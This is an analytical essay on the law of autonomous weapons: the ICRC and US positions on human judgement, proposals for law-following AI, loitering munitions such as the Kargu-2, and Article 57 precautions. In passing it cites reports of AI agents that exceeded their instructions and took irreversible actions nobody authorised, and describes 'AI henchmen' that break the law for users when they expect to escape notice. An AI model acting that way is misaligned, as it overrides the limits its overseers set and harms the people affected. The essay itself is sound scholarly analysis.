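The parties to the CCW, including the United States, endorsed eleven Guiding Principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to such weapons, and human beings must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. This responsibility lasts throughout a weapon's life, from design to use. Under the principles, armed forces should also operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command.

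Another principle is that governments should not treat the weapons as human when making policy. A general who tells reporters that a drone decided to hit a truck makes a calculation sound like a choice, and may leave the impression that nobody in the army made a choice. The principle also counts against the argument that IHL cannot govern a strike because the machine decides to attack. The ICRC notes that some proponents of AWS speak of the system's "decision", and replies that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

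The principles do not specify what the responsible people must do, or when. They allow human involvement to take various forms at various stages. A state could therefore claim to have followed them if its engineers tested a weapon thoroughly and a general then approved it for use across a province. States probably could not have agreed on anything more specific, since the CCW works by consensus. The principles also do not close the responsibility gap, because a state can promise to hold the general responsible without the general having any control over what the weapon does.

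In the report of their 2019 session, the Geneva experts called human judgement "essential" for ensuring that these weapons are used in compliance with international law. They agreed on this without settling whether the judgement had to concern a particular attack. The ICRC says that "context-specific judgement by humans" has since become common in states' commentaries on the principles. This shows that many governments favour requiring judgement about the particular attack, but not that all of them accept the requirement as existing law.

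### The ICRC's case against delegation

The ICRC states the stricter view most fully in its position paper of October 2025, reissued in March 2026. The ICRC argues that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and that they cannot delegate this to a machine process. In its view, machines may perform technical tasks, but a person has to judge, in the specific context, whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

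The ICRC bases its argument partly on the fact that states and armed groups can meet their duties only through people. This fact gives the ICRC's position little support, because the Department of Defense also holds that people must comply with the law, and the officer who launched the weapon over the road did decide upon an attack. It shows that someone has to act, but not that the person must judge each target or may not rely on a machine to sort trucks from tractors.

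The ICRC's better argument is that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective call for assessments that depend on context and values, which nobody can reduce entirely to a quantitative formula. If so, no target profile can contain the whole legal test, and a person has to supply what it leaves out. Sassòli would dispute this, since he thinks targeting requires only an objective assessment of facts. How much the person has to add also depends on the target, ranging from almost nothing for an incoming missile to a great deal for a truck.

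Nobody intervenes after an AWS is activated, so human judgement has to come before activation. The ICRC therefore proposes that a separate attack occurs each time an AWS selects and engages a specific person or object, and that all of these attacks begin when a person activates the weapon. It acknowledges that opinions differ on what counts as an attack, but finds support in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

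If the officer's weapon can hit ten trucks, the officer may therefore be starting ten attacks at once, and has to be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful. The Article 36 group worried that an army could call a month of strikes a single attack, but under the proposal this would not remove the officer's duty to consider each strike. The proposal also means that an attack on a truck can begin before the truck has left its garage. This is odd, but something similar is true of mines, since a soldier who lays one has duties before any vehicle comes along.

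### Can a device perform a person's duty?

People often meet their obligations by installing a device. A landlord who must keep a flat warm can fit a thermostat, and the tenant cannot complain that the landlord never thought about the temperature on a particular night. But a judge who must hear a case cannot leave it to a program, because even if the program always reached the correct verdict, the judge would not have heard the parties. The manual's premise is compatible with treating an officer like the landlord, while the ICRC treats the officer more like the judge.

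Devices can help an attacker fulfil some of the duties in the rules on attacks, while others require a person to decide. An attacker must not direct attacks at civilians, and a weapon that reliably avoids them helps the attacker obey that rule. Devices can also help with the duty to verify targets, as radar and night sights already do. The proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I, however, requires planners to refrain from deciding to launch an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm. A computer can estimate the number of deaths, but somebody has to consider the estimate and decide whether to go ahead. An army that released its weapons whenever a program's output allowed it would not fulfil this duty, even if the program's calculations were excellent.

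The Department of Defense can accept all this, since its directive also requires human judgement over the use of force. The remaining dispute is about how closely that judgement must be tied to a particular attack. Both sides can accept a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, but they may disagree about a weapon that patrols a province's roads for a week, looking for trucks of a certain shape. Suppose tests show that very few of the trucks it hits will be civilian, and a commander considers the expected harm acceptable given the military advantage. An official who relied only on the manual's premise could consider that decision lawful. But it would be hard to explain how the commander had verified the targets, since the commander knew only what proportion of them would probably be military.

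The ICRC would object to the patrol because a truck's legal status may change between activation and strike. It would allow the use of AWS only against types of target whose status is likely to remain stable, which in practice mostly means things that are military by nature. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the ban on delegation harder to understand. When a weapon matches a radar signature to a missile battery, it performs what the ICRC would call a technical task, yet the match also settles for practical purposes that the object is a military objective. The user has judged the category in advance, and the machine identifies which objects belong to it. If that is acceptable for missile batteries, the trouble with trucks is the evidence rather than delegation as such. A truck's shape is poor evidence of its legal status, so the officer lacks good enough grounds for the strike. An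 American military lawyer could make the same objection without contradicting the manual.

The ICRC and the directive disagree more sharply about whether it is enough to know a weapon's performance as a matter of probability. IHL bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, however carefully they are used, although Wood writes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that distinction concerns uses of weapons and not the weapons themselves. The ICRC thinks the ban on indiscriminate weapons would probably cover complex swarms of machine-learning weapons whose behaviour emerges from their interaction. Users can know such a swarm's performance only as a set of probabilities, and the ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. The directive accepts "sufficient confidence" as a standard for autonomous weapons in general.

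If a weapon were indiscriminate whenever its users knew only the probabilities of what it would hit, artillery would be unlawful too, because gunners cannot say exactly where a shell will land. The ICRC could reply that shells scatter around a point the gunner chose, so the gunner knows where to look for civilians. A swarm may hit anything in its area that its software mistakes for a target, perhaps because of a resemblance no person would notice. That is a good reason to demand smaller areas and more testing for swarms, but it doesn't show that statistical evidence could never be enough.

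An example in a July 2026 Just Security article tests both readings on clearly military targets. Reconnaissance aircraft detect a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Because the operator selected a particular formation, the swarm might count as semi-autonomous under the directive at launch and so avoid the senior review. The article asks whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It suggests that this would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and that it would be unclear whether the commander could be held responsible if the drones then violated the law.

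A tank is still a military objective after it leaves its formation, so scattering does not necessarily make the tanks unlawful targets. But a tank that was in an open field may now be parked between two houses. The ICRC says that the user must account for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. Tanks under threat can be expected to seek cover, so the commander should have considered the houses before launching, and should have kept the swarm out of the village if the risk to the people there was too great. A commander could not tell from the Department of Defense's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the village had to be considered, but the Department could reach the same conclusion through the rules on precautions, which bind its commanders in any case.

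## Proposals to make the machine itself a bearer of duties

The Department of Defense and the ICRC disagree about how closely a person must judge each attack, but they agree that a weapon has no duties of its own. States could change that by treaty. The law of war has been extended to new parties before, and now binds armed groups that never signed its treaties. National law also places duties on companies, although they have no minds. If neither consent nor a mind is needed to bear a legal duty, a weapon could arguably bear one too.

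Both precedents are weaker than they look because they depend on people. A rule addressed to an armed group works because the group's members can learn the rule and follow it, and much the same is true of companies. An autonomous weapon would be the first addressee with no human members to do this. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for giving legal duties to AI systems, but they write that the modern legal system "always aims its commands at human beings". They accept that the law regulates companies by regulating the people who act for them. For example, a director who deliberately makes a company break the law breaches a duty of good faith.

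### What an addressee must be able to do

A law addressed to landmines, forbidding them to kill civilians, would not change how any mine behaves. Addressing a rule to soldiers makes more sense, and four abilities that soldiers have and mines lack seem to explain why.

Soldiers can understand a rule, which means they can work out what it requires in a case nobody has described to them. For example, a recruit who has learned that nobody may attack the wounded can apply the rule to an enemy driver slumped over the wheel of a truck.

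A rule can also guide soldiers, who can read new rules of engagement on Monday night and act differently on Tuesday as a result. Legal philosophers disagree about how deep this guidance has to go. H. L. A. Hart described an "internal point of view", from which people accept the law as a standard for their own conduct. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had earlier described a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences of breaking the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the possibility of designing AI systems to adopt Hart's attitude. That attitude might make them safer, but an addressee of the law does not need it. The law binds the bad man as firmly as anyone else, and it is enough that the rule can affect what he does.

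An addressee must also be able to break the rule, which is why a landslide that buries a village violates no law. This requirement creates a problem for anyone who hopes that machines will fight more lawfully than people. Sassòli's hope rested partly on the idea that a robot cannot choose to disobey, and a weapon that could make that choice would lose this advantage.

Finally, an addressee has to be answerable for a breach. Others must be able to demand an explanation from it, make it pay compensation, or punish it in a way that matters to it.

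| | Understands the rule | The rule guides it | Can break the rule | Can answer for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No | No | No | No |
| Military dog | No, only commands | No, its training and its handler do | It can disobey its handler, but not knowingly break the law | No, though its handler can retrain it |
| Company | Yes, through its staff | Yes, through its staff and procedures | Yes | Yes, it can pay damages and a court can dissolve it |
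| Frozen target classifier | No | No, though its outputs may match the rule | No, it can only be wrong | No, though an army can withdraw it |
| Language-model agent of 2026 | Largely | Partly, and not reliably | Yes, it can act against a rule it is able to explain | No, it owns nothing and may exist in many copies |

A dog is a useful comparison for a weapon that learns, because it goes on learning in the field and may ignore a command or bite the wrong person. Yet the law of war places duties on the handler, not the dog. The handler must keep the dog on a leash where it might attack a child. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a New York appeal court that said in 2014 that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, and they remark that the old practice of prosecuting animals now seems strange. So the law can control something that learns and has a will of its own without giving it duties. This works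 for dogs partly because the handler is usually close by and people have long experience of what dogs do. An officer who launches a learning weapon over a road may have neither advantage.

The language-model agent, a program built around a language model that can plan and carry out tasks on a computer, comes closest to meeting the requirements. In 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams. By spring 2025, the company's o3 model was earning several A+ grades, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Developers also give their models rules in ordinary language, and OpenAI's rules include complying with applicable laws. But agents do not always follow their rules. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, refer to published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions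 and took irreversible actions that nobody had authorised. An agent that can act outside its instructions is a better candidate for legal duties than a landmine is, but that is little reason to arm it.

Some lawyers would not accept good exam results as evidence of understanding. *Double elevation* (Kalpouzos, 2020) argues for a law of war that involves emotion and imagination and that no algorithm can capture. Those may be qualities of a good commander, but they are too high a standard for an addressee of the law, because the law also binds soldiers who lack imagination.

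### Arkin's ethical governor

In the 2000s the American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a software check, the "ethical governor", to stop a robot from carrying out unlawful strikes. Engineers would first translate the law of war and the rules of engagement into formal constraints. The governor would then check each strike planned by the robot's other software against those constraints and block any that breached one. An army might, for instance, forbid firing at anything within a hundred metres of a marked ambulance.

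Liu (2012), in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems*, summarises Arkin's reasons for thinking that robots could follow the law better than soldiers. Some resemble Sassòli's, but Arkin also argues that a robot could combine readings from many sensors to confirm a target. Liu also reports a reply from another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, that better sensors do not help if the computer cannot interpret what they detect. They might show that something is a human being, but not much more. A governor has the same weakness, because a constraint about civilians has no effect when the robot has classified a family's truck as a troop carrier.

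The technique now looks dated because language models can interpret laws written in ordinary language. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that earlier legal scholarship often assumed computers could not do this, so programmers would have to hard-code a small, fixed set of rules. But the governor still clearly shows how conforming to a rule differs from being bound by it.

A weapon conforms to the rule of distinction if it strikes only military objectives. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) similarly observes that AI agents' behaviour will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. But a rule binds someone if the law places the duty on them, whether or not they obey it. A soldier who shoots a prisoner commits a crime because he breaks a rule that binds him. A robot with a perfect governor would conform to every rule without being bound by any. It would respond to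 constraints that engineers wrote, and would follow them even if the engineers had mistranslated the treaty, so the law would not even guide it directly.

Liu's account blurs this distinction a little. He borrows the legal scholar Peter Cane's idea that responsibility includes both the duties someone has before acting and accountability for what they have done. Liu says that engineers can program the duty into a weapon but not the accountability. Strictly speaking, they can program only behaviour that matches the duty, and the duty stays with the people who already had it. This supports Liu's main worry, that better compliance by machines would not settle who is accountable when they fail.

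### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues go further and propose that the law bind the machine itself by treating AI agents as "legal actors", a term they coined for entities that the law recognises as taking their own actions and having duties. A legal actor need not be a legal person, because it need not have any rights. They argue that an AI agent could have duties without rights, just as a person in a coma has rights but cannot be expected to perform duties. They acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and say that it should not serve as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, suggests a less troubling comparison with Spain's "entities without legal personality".

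Their case rests on what the agents can do. They answer the objection that an AI system is only a tool by comparing it to a knife. They agree that we rightly blame the stabber and not the knife, but argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They want developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders, rather than "AI henchmen" that break the law for their user's benefit when they think they can get away with it.

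They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being sued. They also note that soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. That duty is probably the best reason to extend the idea to weapons, since a law-following weapon, unlike an ordinary one, would refuse an order to shoot prisoners.

Many offences require a mental state such as intent, which a machine may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer the equivalent of intent from an agent's instructions, or from the reasoning some models write out before they act. Legislators could also write offences for AI agents that leave out the mental element. This difficulty is smaller in IHL than in criminal law. If the duty to verify targets applied to a weapon, a tribunal could find a breach without having to decide what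 the weapon intended.

The proposal is harder to apply to the weapons that armies actually have. O'Keefe and colleagues limit it to agents that work on computers and leave robotics aside. The classifier that picks out trucks on the road cannot read a rule, so their reason for imposing duties does not apply to it. An army could pair the classifier with a language model that can accurately recall the Geneva Conventions, but that model would still need information about who was in the truck.

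O'Keefe and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop that brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge in August 2025 and included a session on autonomous weapons. They observe that IHL mainly regulates how armies use weapons, and only sometimes how engineers design them. They suggest that a requirement to build law-following weapons would fit best where rules about use cannot ensure compliance, which may be the case when a weapon is highly autonomous and its supervisors can do little. They also warn against making weapons too cautious, because one that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target may endanger the soldiers who depend on it.

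The article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build agents that refuse to take any action that breaches a designated treaty. It mentions military systems that comply automatically with the laws of war as one possible use. The agents would not be legal actors, and the article considers legal personhood for them superfluous and potentially counterproductive. Their actions would legally count as acts of the state that deployed them.

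If this is feasible, it is hard to see how a legal duty would change the weapon's behaviour. The weapon would refuse to shoot prisoners because its engineers built it to refuse, whether or not a treaty also gave it a duty. O'Keefe and colleagues think that, regardless of any effect on behaviour, it would be unjust if people could get rid of the duties a human assistant would have had by giving the job to an AI agent. This argument has some force, but the officer and the state still have their duties when a weapon replaces a soldier.

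### Weapon, combatant or legal agent

Liu is mainly concerned with how to classify autonomous systems, which he thinks fall between weapons and combatants. They are more than weapons because they carry weapons and have some autonomy over whether to use them. But they are not combatants either, because the protections given to combatants imply that combatants are human. Liu illustrates the problem with surrender, which takes place between combatants, so nobody can surrender to a weapon alone. Iraqi soldiers did in effect surrender to an American drone during the first Gulf War, but that drone had a human operator, and an autonomous weapon may have no one to receive a surrender.

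Liu stops short of treating the systems as combatants because of the profound implications for IHL. Akkus (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, goes further and says that systems without meaningful human control are not strictly weapons but "robot combatants". This doesn't follow. Less human control means that people do less to direct a weapon's violence, but it doesn't make the weapon a soldier. A landmine is not a combatant, even though nobody controls it after laying it. *Autonomous weapon systems*, a page on the University of Queensland's law site, finds a similar mistake in some common criticisms. People who say that these weapons are inherently illegal because they cannot judge proportionality treat the weapon as a stand-in for its operator.

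In *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, Hughes (2020) agrees that autonomous weapons act as both weapon and fighter, but tries to fit them into existing law. Hughes treats them as the legal agents of the people who control them, meaning that they act on those people's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller. The people in control form four layers. Political leaders decide whether to fight with autonomous weapons at all, and procurement officials review the weapons and approve them for particular situations. Developers determine how a weapon recognises targets and civilians, and users decide how to employ it in an attack. If the people in every layer apply the law correctly, the weapon is free to do only what the law permits.

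This approach helps investigate the strike on the family's truck. The developers may have trained the classifier on too few civilian vehicles, or the officer may have used it on a public road when the reviewers had approved it only for open desert. Either would be a person's failure to meet a duty, whether or not the weapon had duties too.

The comparison with legal agents is less helpful. As O'Keefe and colleagues explain, an agent in ordinary law has an independent duty to obey the law and is personally liable for unlawful acts, even those the principal ordered. Hughes uses only the principal's responsibility for what the agent does, so the argument would be much the same if the weapon were called a tool.

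Hughes also relies on the claim that no machine can operate beyond its programming and instructions or the control of its developers and users. The thesis quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who thought that a machine, if asked why it had acted as it did, would ultimately have to answer, "Because you told me to." That answer fits a program that someone wrote line by line, but it poorly describes a neural network that mistakes a tractor for a tank. People trained, approved and launched the network, but nobody told it to make that mistake. Their choices may well make them responsible, but do not show that they had control. The claim is even harder to defend for a weapon that continues to learn in the field. Hughes has therefore adopted Sassòli's assumption about control without showing that it is true.

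Blycha and colleagues propose a technical way to connect machines to people, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Their definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons. Each system would be entered in a register as a legal object and tied to one or more legal persons. Digital legal instruments would set out what the system may do, and software would check each act against them and against the law in force at that moment. The authority to act could be revoked. Despite its name, the architecture places no duty on the machine. Registration would make it possible to trace the legal persons tied to a weapon, much as a number plate lets the police find a car's owner.

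If the officer's weapon worked this way, its software might confirm before each strike that the officer's authority covered that stretch of road at that hour, and keep a record for investigators. The mechanism resembles Arkin's governor, but also identifies a responsible person by name. This would make it harder for everyone involved to deny responsibility, but a weapon with valid authority could still hit the wrong truck.

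Blycha and colleagues also answer deployers who say they could not have predicted what their system did. Negligence law requires that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about. Since agents are known to act unexpectedly, that unpredictability is part of the risk the deployer took. The same reasoning could apply to an officer who knows that a learning weapon sometimes changes in ways nobody intended, but it would be of limited use in a war crimes trial, where carelessness is generally not enough for a conviction.

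### Could the machine's duties shelter people?

Even a machine that understood the law could not be held responsible in the usual ways for breaking it. Liu doubts that punishing a machine would serve any purpose or be appropriate. Prison deters people because they value their freedom, and nobody has shown that a weapon values anything. It may also be unclear which machine to punish. *How to Count AIs* points out that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a particular harm. Suppose an army runs the same software in four hundred drones and one of them hits the family's truck. Deleting that drone's software would leave the fault in the other 399. Retraining all of them would correct the fault, but that is a repair the army should make whether or not the drones have duties.

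The machine could not compensate the family's relatives either, because it owns nothing. The law could require the army to set money aside for each weapon, but then the army would be paying, which a rule addressed to the state could also require. Companies can pay compensation themselves because they have their own assets.

Some participants in the Cambridge workshop argued that nobody could fairly try an AI agent for violating a duty unless it had procedural rights, such as the right to a lawyer and the right to appeal. The report says this seems correct, which weakens the original idea that an AI agent could have duties without rights.

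O'Keefe and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties because their plan does not depend on punishing machines. They want developers to build obedience to the law into the agents, and the law to penalise people who develop or deploy agents without it. The plan is coherent, but it means that people face the sanctions attached to a machine's duties.

Critics fear that giving machines legal duties might let people escape responsibility too. Hughes rejects legal personhood for autonomous weapons, arguing that it would shield human actors from accountability, and several workshop participants worried that calling AI agents "legal actors" would draw attention away from the companies that make them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the machine's duties would supplement human duties, and that developers and users would have their own obligation to ensure that their agents follow the law. The law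 already combines duties in this way. When a soldier murders a prisoner, the soldier is guilty of a crime and the state is also responsible, and neither can use the other's responsibility as an excuse.

Logically, then, a weapon's duties need not shield anyone from responsibility. Whether they do in practice depends on how lawmakers define the accompanying human duties. If the officer must still refrain from attacks that can be expected to cause excessive civilian harm, the weapon's duties change nothing for the officer. But if the officer only has to use a weapon that someone has certified as complying with the law, the certificate may be a complete defence, and only the weapon would be in breach for the deaths on the road.

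Some ideas in the workshop report would move the law in that direction. One proposal would lower the standard of care for developers the more reasonably the AI system had behaved. The report also says it would be unjust to hold people fully responsible when their AI system behaved much more culpably than they did, for instance by using criminal means to carry out an innocent command. That may be fair to someone whose AI office assistant commits fraud. But applied to weapons, it would let an officer cite the weapon's conduct as a reason for leniency, even though the officer chose to launch it.

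States could guard against this with a treaty clause providing that a machine's duties never reduce anyone else's. The proposal would then do little harm, but its main benefit in war would still be doubtful. A weapon built not to shoot prisoners is most valuable when its own government orders the shooting, and a government prepared to give that order could also choose software that would carry it out.

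## Loitering munitions: who owes each duty in an attack

If weapons have no duties, lawyers should be able to name the people who do. Loitering munitions make this difficult because hours can pass between launch and strike, and by then there may be nobody watching.

A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. Its crew sets a search area and a target profile, then launches it. The munition circles the area, and if its sensor readings match the profile, it dives at their source and explodes. Many models send video to an operator who picks the target, and in that mode they are not AWS. Some of these models can also strike without anyone's approval.

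### The Harpy and the Kargu-2

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case from the ICRC's casebook, reprints a 2021 Verge article explaining how it works. A crew fires it from the ground into a target area, where it can stay for up to nine hours and drop onto any such radar whose emissions it picks up. Soldiers often switch their radars off because the emissions give away their position, so the Harpy has to be able to wait until they switch one on again.

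This is a narrow target profile, and few civilian objects resemble the target. The analyst Zak Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down the street would not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. The profile still has to exclude civilian emitters such as airport radars, and a military radar may stand next to a block of flats.

The Kargu-2, a quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, relies on camera images. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself by machine vision. STM advertised onboard machine-learning algorithms for use against stationary or moving targets, including vehicles and people. Images identify targets less reliably than radar emissions do. Kallenborn feared that such software might mistake a child for a soldier, and cited a study in which changing a single pixel changed a vision system's output.

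The Kargu-2 became famous because of Libya's civil war. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that forces of the Government of National Accord pursued the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys in 2020, and that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted them down. It added that these autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

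Some news reports presented this as perhaps the first time that autonomous weapons had hunted people, but the panel did not establish that they had. It identified a Kargu-2 in Libya and held Turkey responsible for supplying it in breach of the arms embargo. It also listed a Harpy among the weapons supplied to the same side. Its sentence joins the kinds of weapon with "or", so it is unclear which kind struck which convoy. The panel did not say whether any Kargu-2 attacked with its data link off, or whether one killed anybody. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Pantsir air-defence systems, although The Verge took it to mean Haftar's forces. STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

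An outsider would struggle to settle the matter because, as Kallenborn pointed out, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not someone is controlling it. Weapons with little or no data link may also leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

Reports from Ukraine in 2026 describe autonomous target selection more directly. *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that a Russian drone independently selected and struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July, killing three civilians. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that Ukrainian investigators describe drones that identify objects by computer vision and make a decision without contacting a ground operator. The OECD entry calls the strike one of the first confirmed cases of its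 kind, but it is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, and the investigators belong to one side in the war. It is also easier to show that a drone could select a target by itself than to show that it selected the petrol station by itself.

If the account is right, it illustrates the legal problem. A petrol station is normally civilian, and a picture of the pumps doesn't show whether the station is fuelling army vehicles, so somebody had to find out before the launch.

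Such strikes still seem unusual. Mathrubhumi notes that most drones in Ukraine rely on human operators, and Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine's own rules ban fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

### Article 57, clause by clause

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I contains the rules on precautions in attack. Suppose a brigade sends loitering munitions over a road to look for enemy trucks. An intelligence officer reports on the traffic. A targeting officer sets the search area, the hours and the target profile. The brigade commander approves the mission, and a crew launches the munitions.

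| Provision | Duty | Whom the text names | Who owes it in the brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in military operations | Nobody | Everyone involved |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" | Targeting officer and commander |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | The same people | Commander for the weapon, targeting officer for the area and hours |
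| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from launching an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | The same people | Commander |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if its illegality becomes apparent | Nobody | Disputed if nobody is watching |
| 57(2)(c) | Give effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | Nobody | Commander, through a unit able to deliver it |
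| 57(3) | Between targets of similar military value, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Nobody | Targeting officer and commander |
| 57(4) | Take all reasonable precautions in operations at sea or in the air | Each party to the conflict | The state, through all of them |

Paragraph 5 adds no duty. It only confirms that nothing in the article authorises attacks on civilians.

The duty of constant care is the broadest, because it covers military operations in general. The ICRC's 1987 commentary defines these as any movements, manoeuvres and other activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, cites the example of an autonomous aircraft that loses contact with its operator and should not then crash into civilian property. Jensen also quotes the *Tallinn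 Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, which says that everyone involved in an operation owes this duty and may never ignore the effects on civilians. The brigade therefore has to consider what its munitions will fly over, and where they will come down if they find no target.

The choice of weapon affects how well the brigade can perform its other duties. If nobody at headquarters can verify individual trucks, the commander may be able to send a munition with a video link so that an operator can check them. The ICRC argues that using an AWS does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. A commander could not defend a bad strike by saying that the munition reacted too fast for anyone to intervene if a supervised munition was available and would have spared the civilians.

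Warnings raise a similar difficulty, since a crew that doesn't know where or when its munition will strike can't easily tell people to leave. A brigade hoping to surprise enemy trucks will usually say that circumstances do not permit a warning, because the enemy would hear it too. But the brigade must close the road to civilian traffic if it can do so without losing the military advantage.

Jensen thinks that paragraph 3, on choosing between targets, is an argument for autonomous weapons, because a machine can stay over an area and gather information for longer, which allows a more careful choice. This may be true of a sophisticated system, but a Harpy does not compare targets. If one radar stands in a field and an equally valuable one stands beside a school, it may attack either. The targeting officer has to compare them beforehand and draw the search area around the field.

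### Those who plan or decide

Delegations at the conference that negotiated the protocol disagreed over the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen quotes the Swiss delegation's complaint that the wording was ambiguous and might burden junior soldiers with a responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Switzerland said it would read the duties as applying only to the high command, and several other delegations had similar worries. According to the 1987 commentary, however, a very large majority wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to make very serious decisions about civilians. The commentary concludes that the high command must train its personnel to make those decisions correctly.

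Rank therefore doesn't determine who owes the duties in paragraph 2(a). The targeting officer owes them because he or she planned the attack, and the commander because he or she decided on it. The launch crew may have done neither. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, someone who only carries out instructions, and may not even know what the target is, has to verify the target only as far as is feasible, but must take appropriate steps on learning that it is protected. A crew member who saw refugees turning onto the road before the launch would at least have to report it.

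Jensen defends this division of labour with an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot flies through bad weather to bomb an enemy position. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb guides itself. The pilot never sees the target clearly and does no legal analysis of it. Armed forces routinely carry out attacks like this, so Jensen sees nothing new in spreading the duties across many people.

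The example supports him on that point, but it differs importantly from the brigade's attack because the targeting cell knew which position the pilot was going to bomb and had examined it. The brigade has examined a type of truck and a stretch of road, and nobody in it knows which truck a munition will hit.

Jensen also extends responsibility under Article 57 to the people who research, produce, review and approve weapons, and concludes that no accountability gap remains. The article's text gives little support for including engineers. Someone who trained a truck classifier two years earlier did not plan an attack on this road or decide to launch one. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports on a workshop in Stockholm where 27 legal experts generally accepted that the duty to take feasible precautions is not, on its face, about a weapon's development.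 Some thought the duty still mattered to designers, because users cannot cancel an attack if the weapon doesn't allow it. Others regarded safeguards such as the ability to cancel as characteristics that a commander has to consider when choosing a weapon.

Present law places no duties on machines, so Jensen is wrong to count the autonomous weapon, at one point, among those who execute attacks and bear the responsibility.

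### Apparent to whom?

The duty in paragraph 2(b) arises only when the illegality of an attack "becomes apparent". Suppose one of the brigade's munitions has no data link and has been circling for three hours when a convoy of aid trucks turns onto the road. Nobody is watching the convoy, though the illegality of a strike would be apparent to anyone who was.

The argument that the duty ends at launch, because nobody can obey it afterwards, is weaker for a loitering munition than for a shell. Jensen writes that some attacks, such as firing a missile or a field gun, cannot be cancelled once they are under way, so the attacker must keep applying the law until launch. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observe that people have been unable to call back their weapons since someone first threw a rock in anger. But a shell usually reaches its target within a minute or two, whereas a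 Harpy may fly for nine hours, and far more can change on the ground in that time. Ending the duty at launch would also give armies a reason not to monitor an attack afterwards.

Jensen also says that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from the weapon's own sensors. This is easiest to reconcile with his point about missiles if "launch" means the munition's final dive rather than its take-off. Germany has similarly argued that the law allows a weapon to deactivate itself and does not always require a human to do it.

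On this approach, the state performs its duty through a device, and a fact becomes apparent when the software detects it. This could work well for changes the designers anticipated. For example, a munition might break off its dive if its camera detected a red cross on the roof of a truck. The approach would not work for facts the sensors cannot detect, such as a ceasefire that began an hour ago. Even a weapon that sensed its surroundings as well as a person does, as Sassòli wanted, would need a radio to receive news of the ceasefire.

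Several states draw the opposite conclusion from paragraph 2(b), that a person must be involved in real time while the weapon applies force. Bruun and colleagues find some support for this in the 1987 commentary, which says that an attacker with no direct view of the target must exercise "even greater caution". But this doesn't show that somebody must always be watching, because an attacker can also be cautious by using the weapon only where there are no civilians.

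The ICRC wants designers to ensure that users can monitor an AWS, intervene and deactivate it in time. If a weapon does not allow this, the ICRC says it must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. These devices would limit how long the munition could threaten the aid convoy, but they would not prevent it from attacking the convoy in its third hour.

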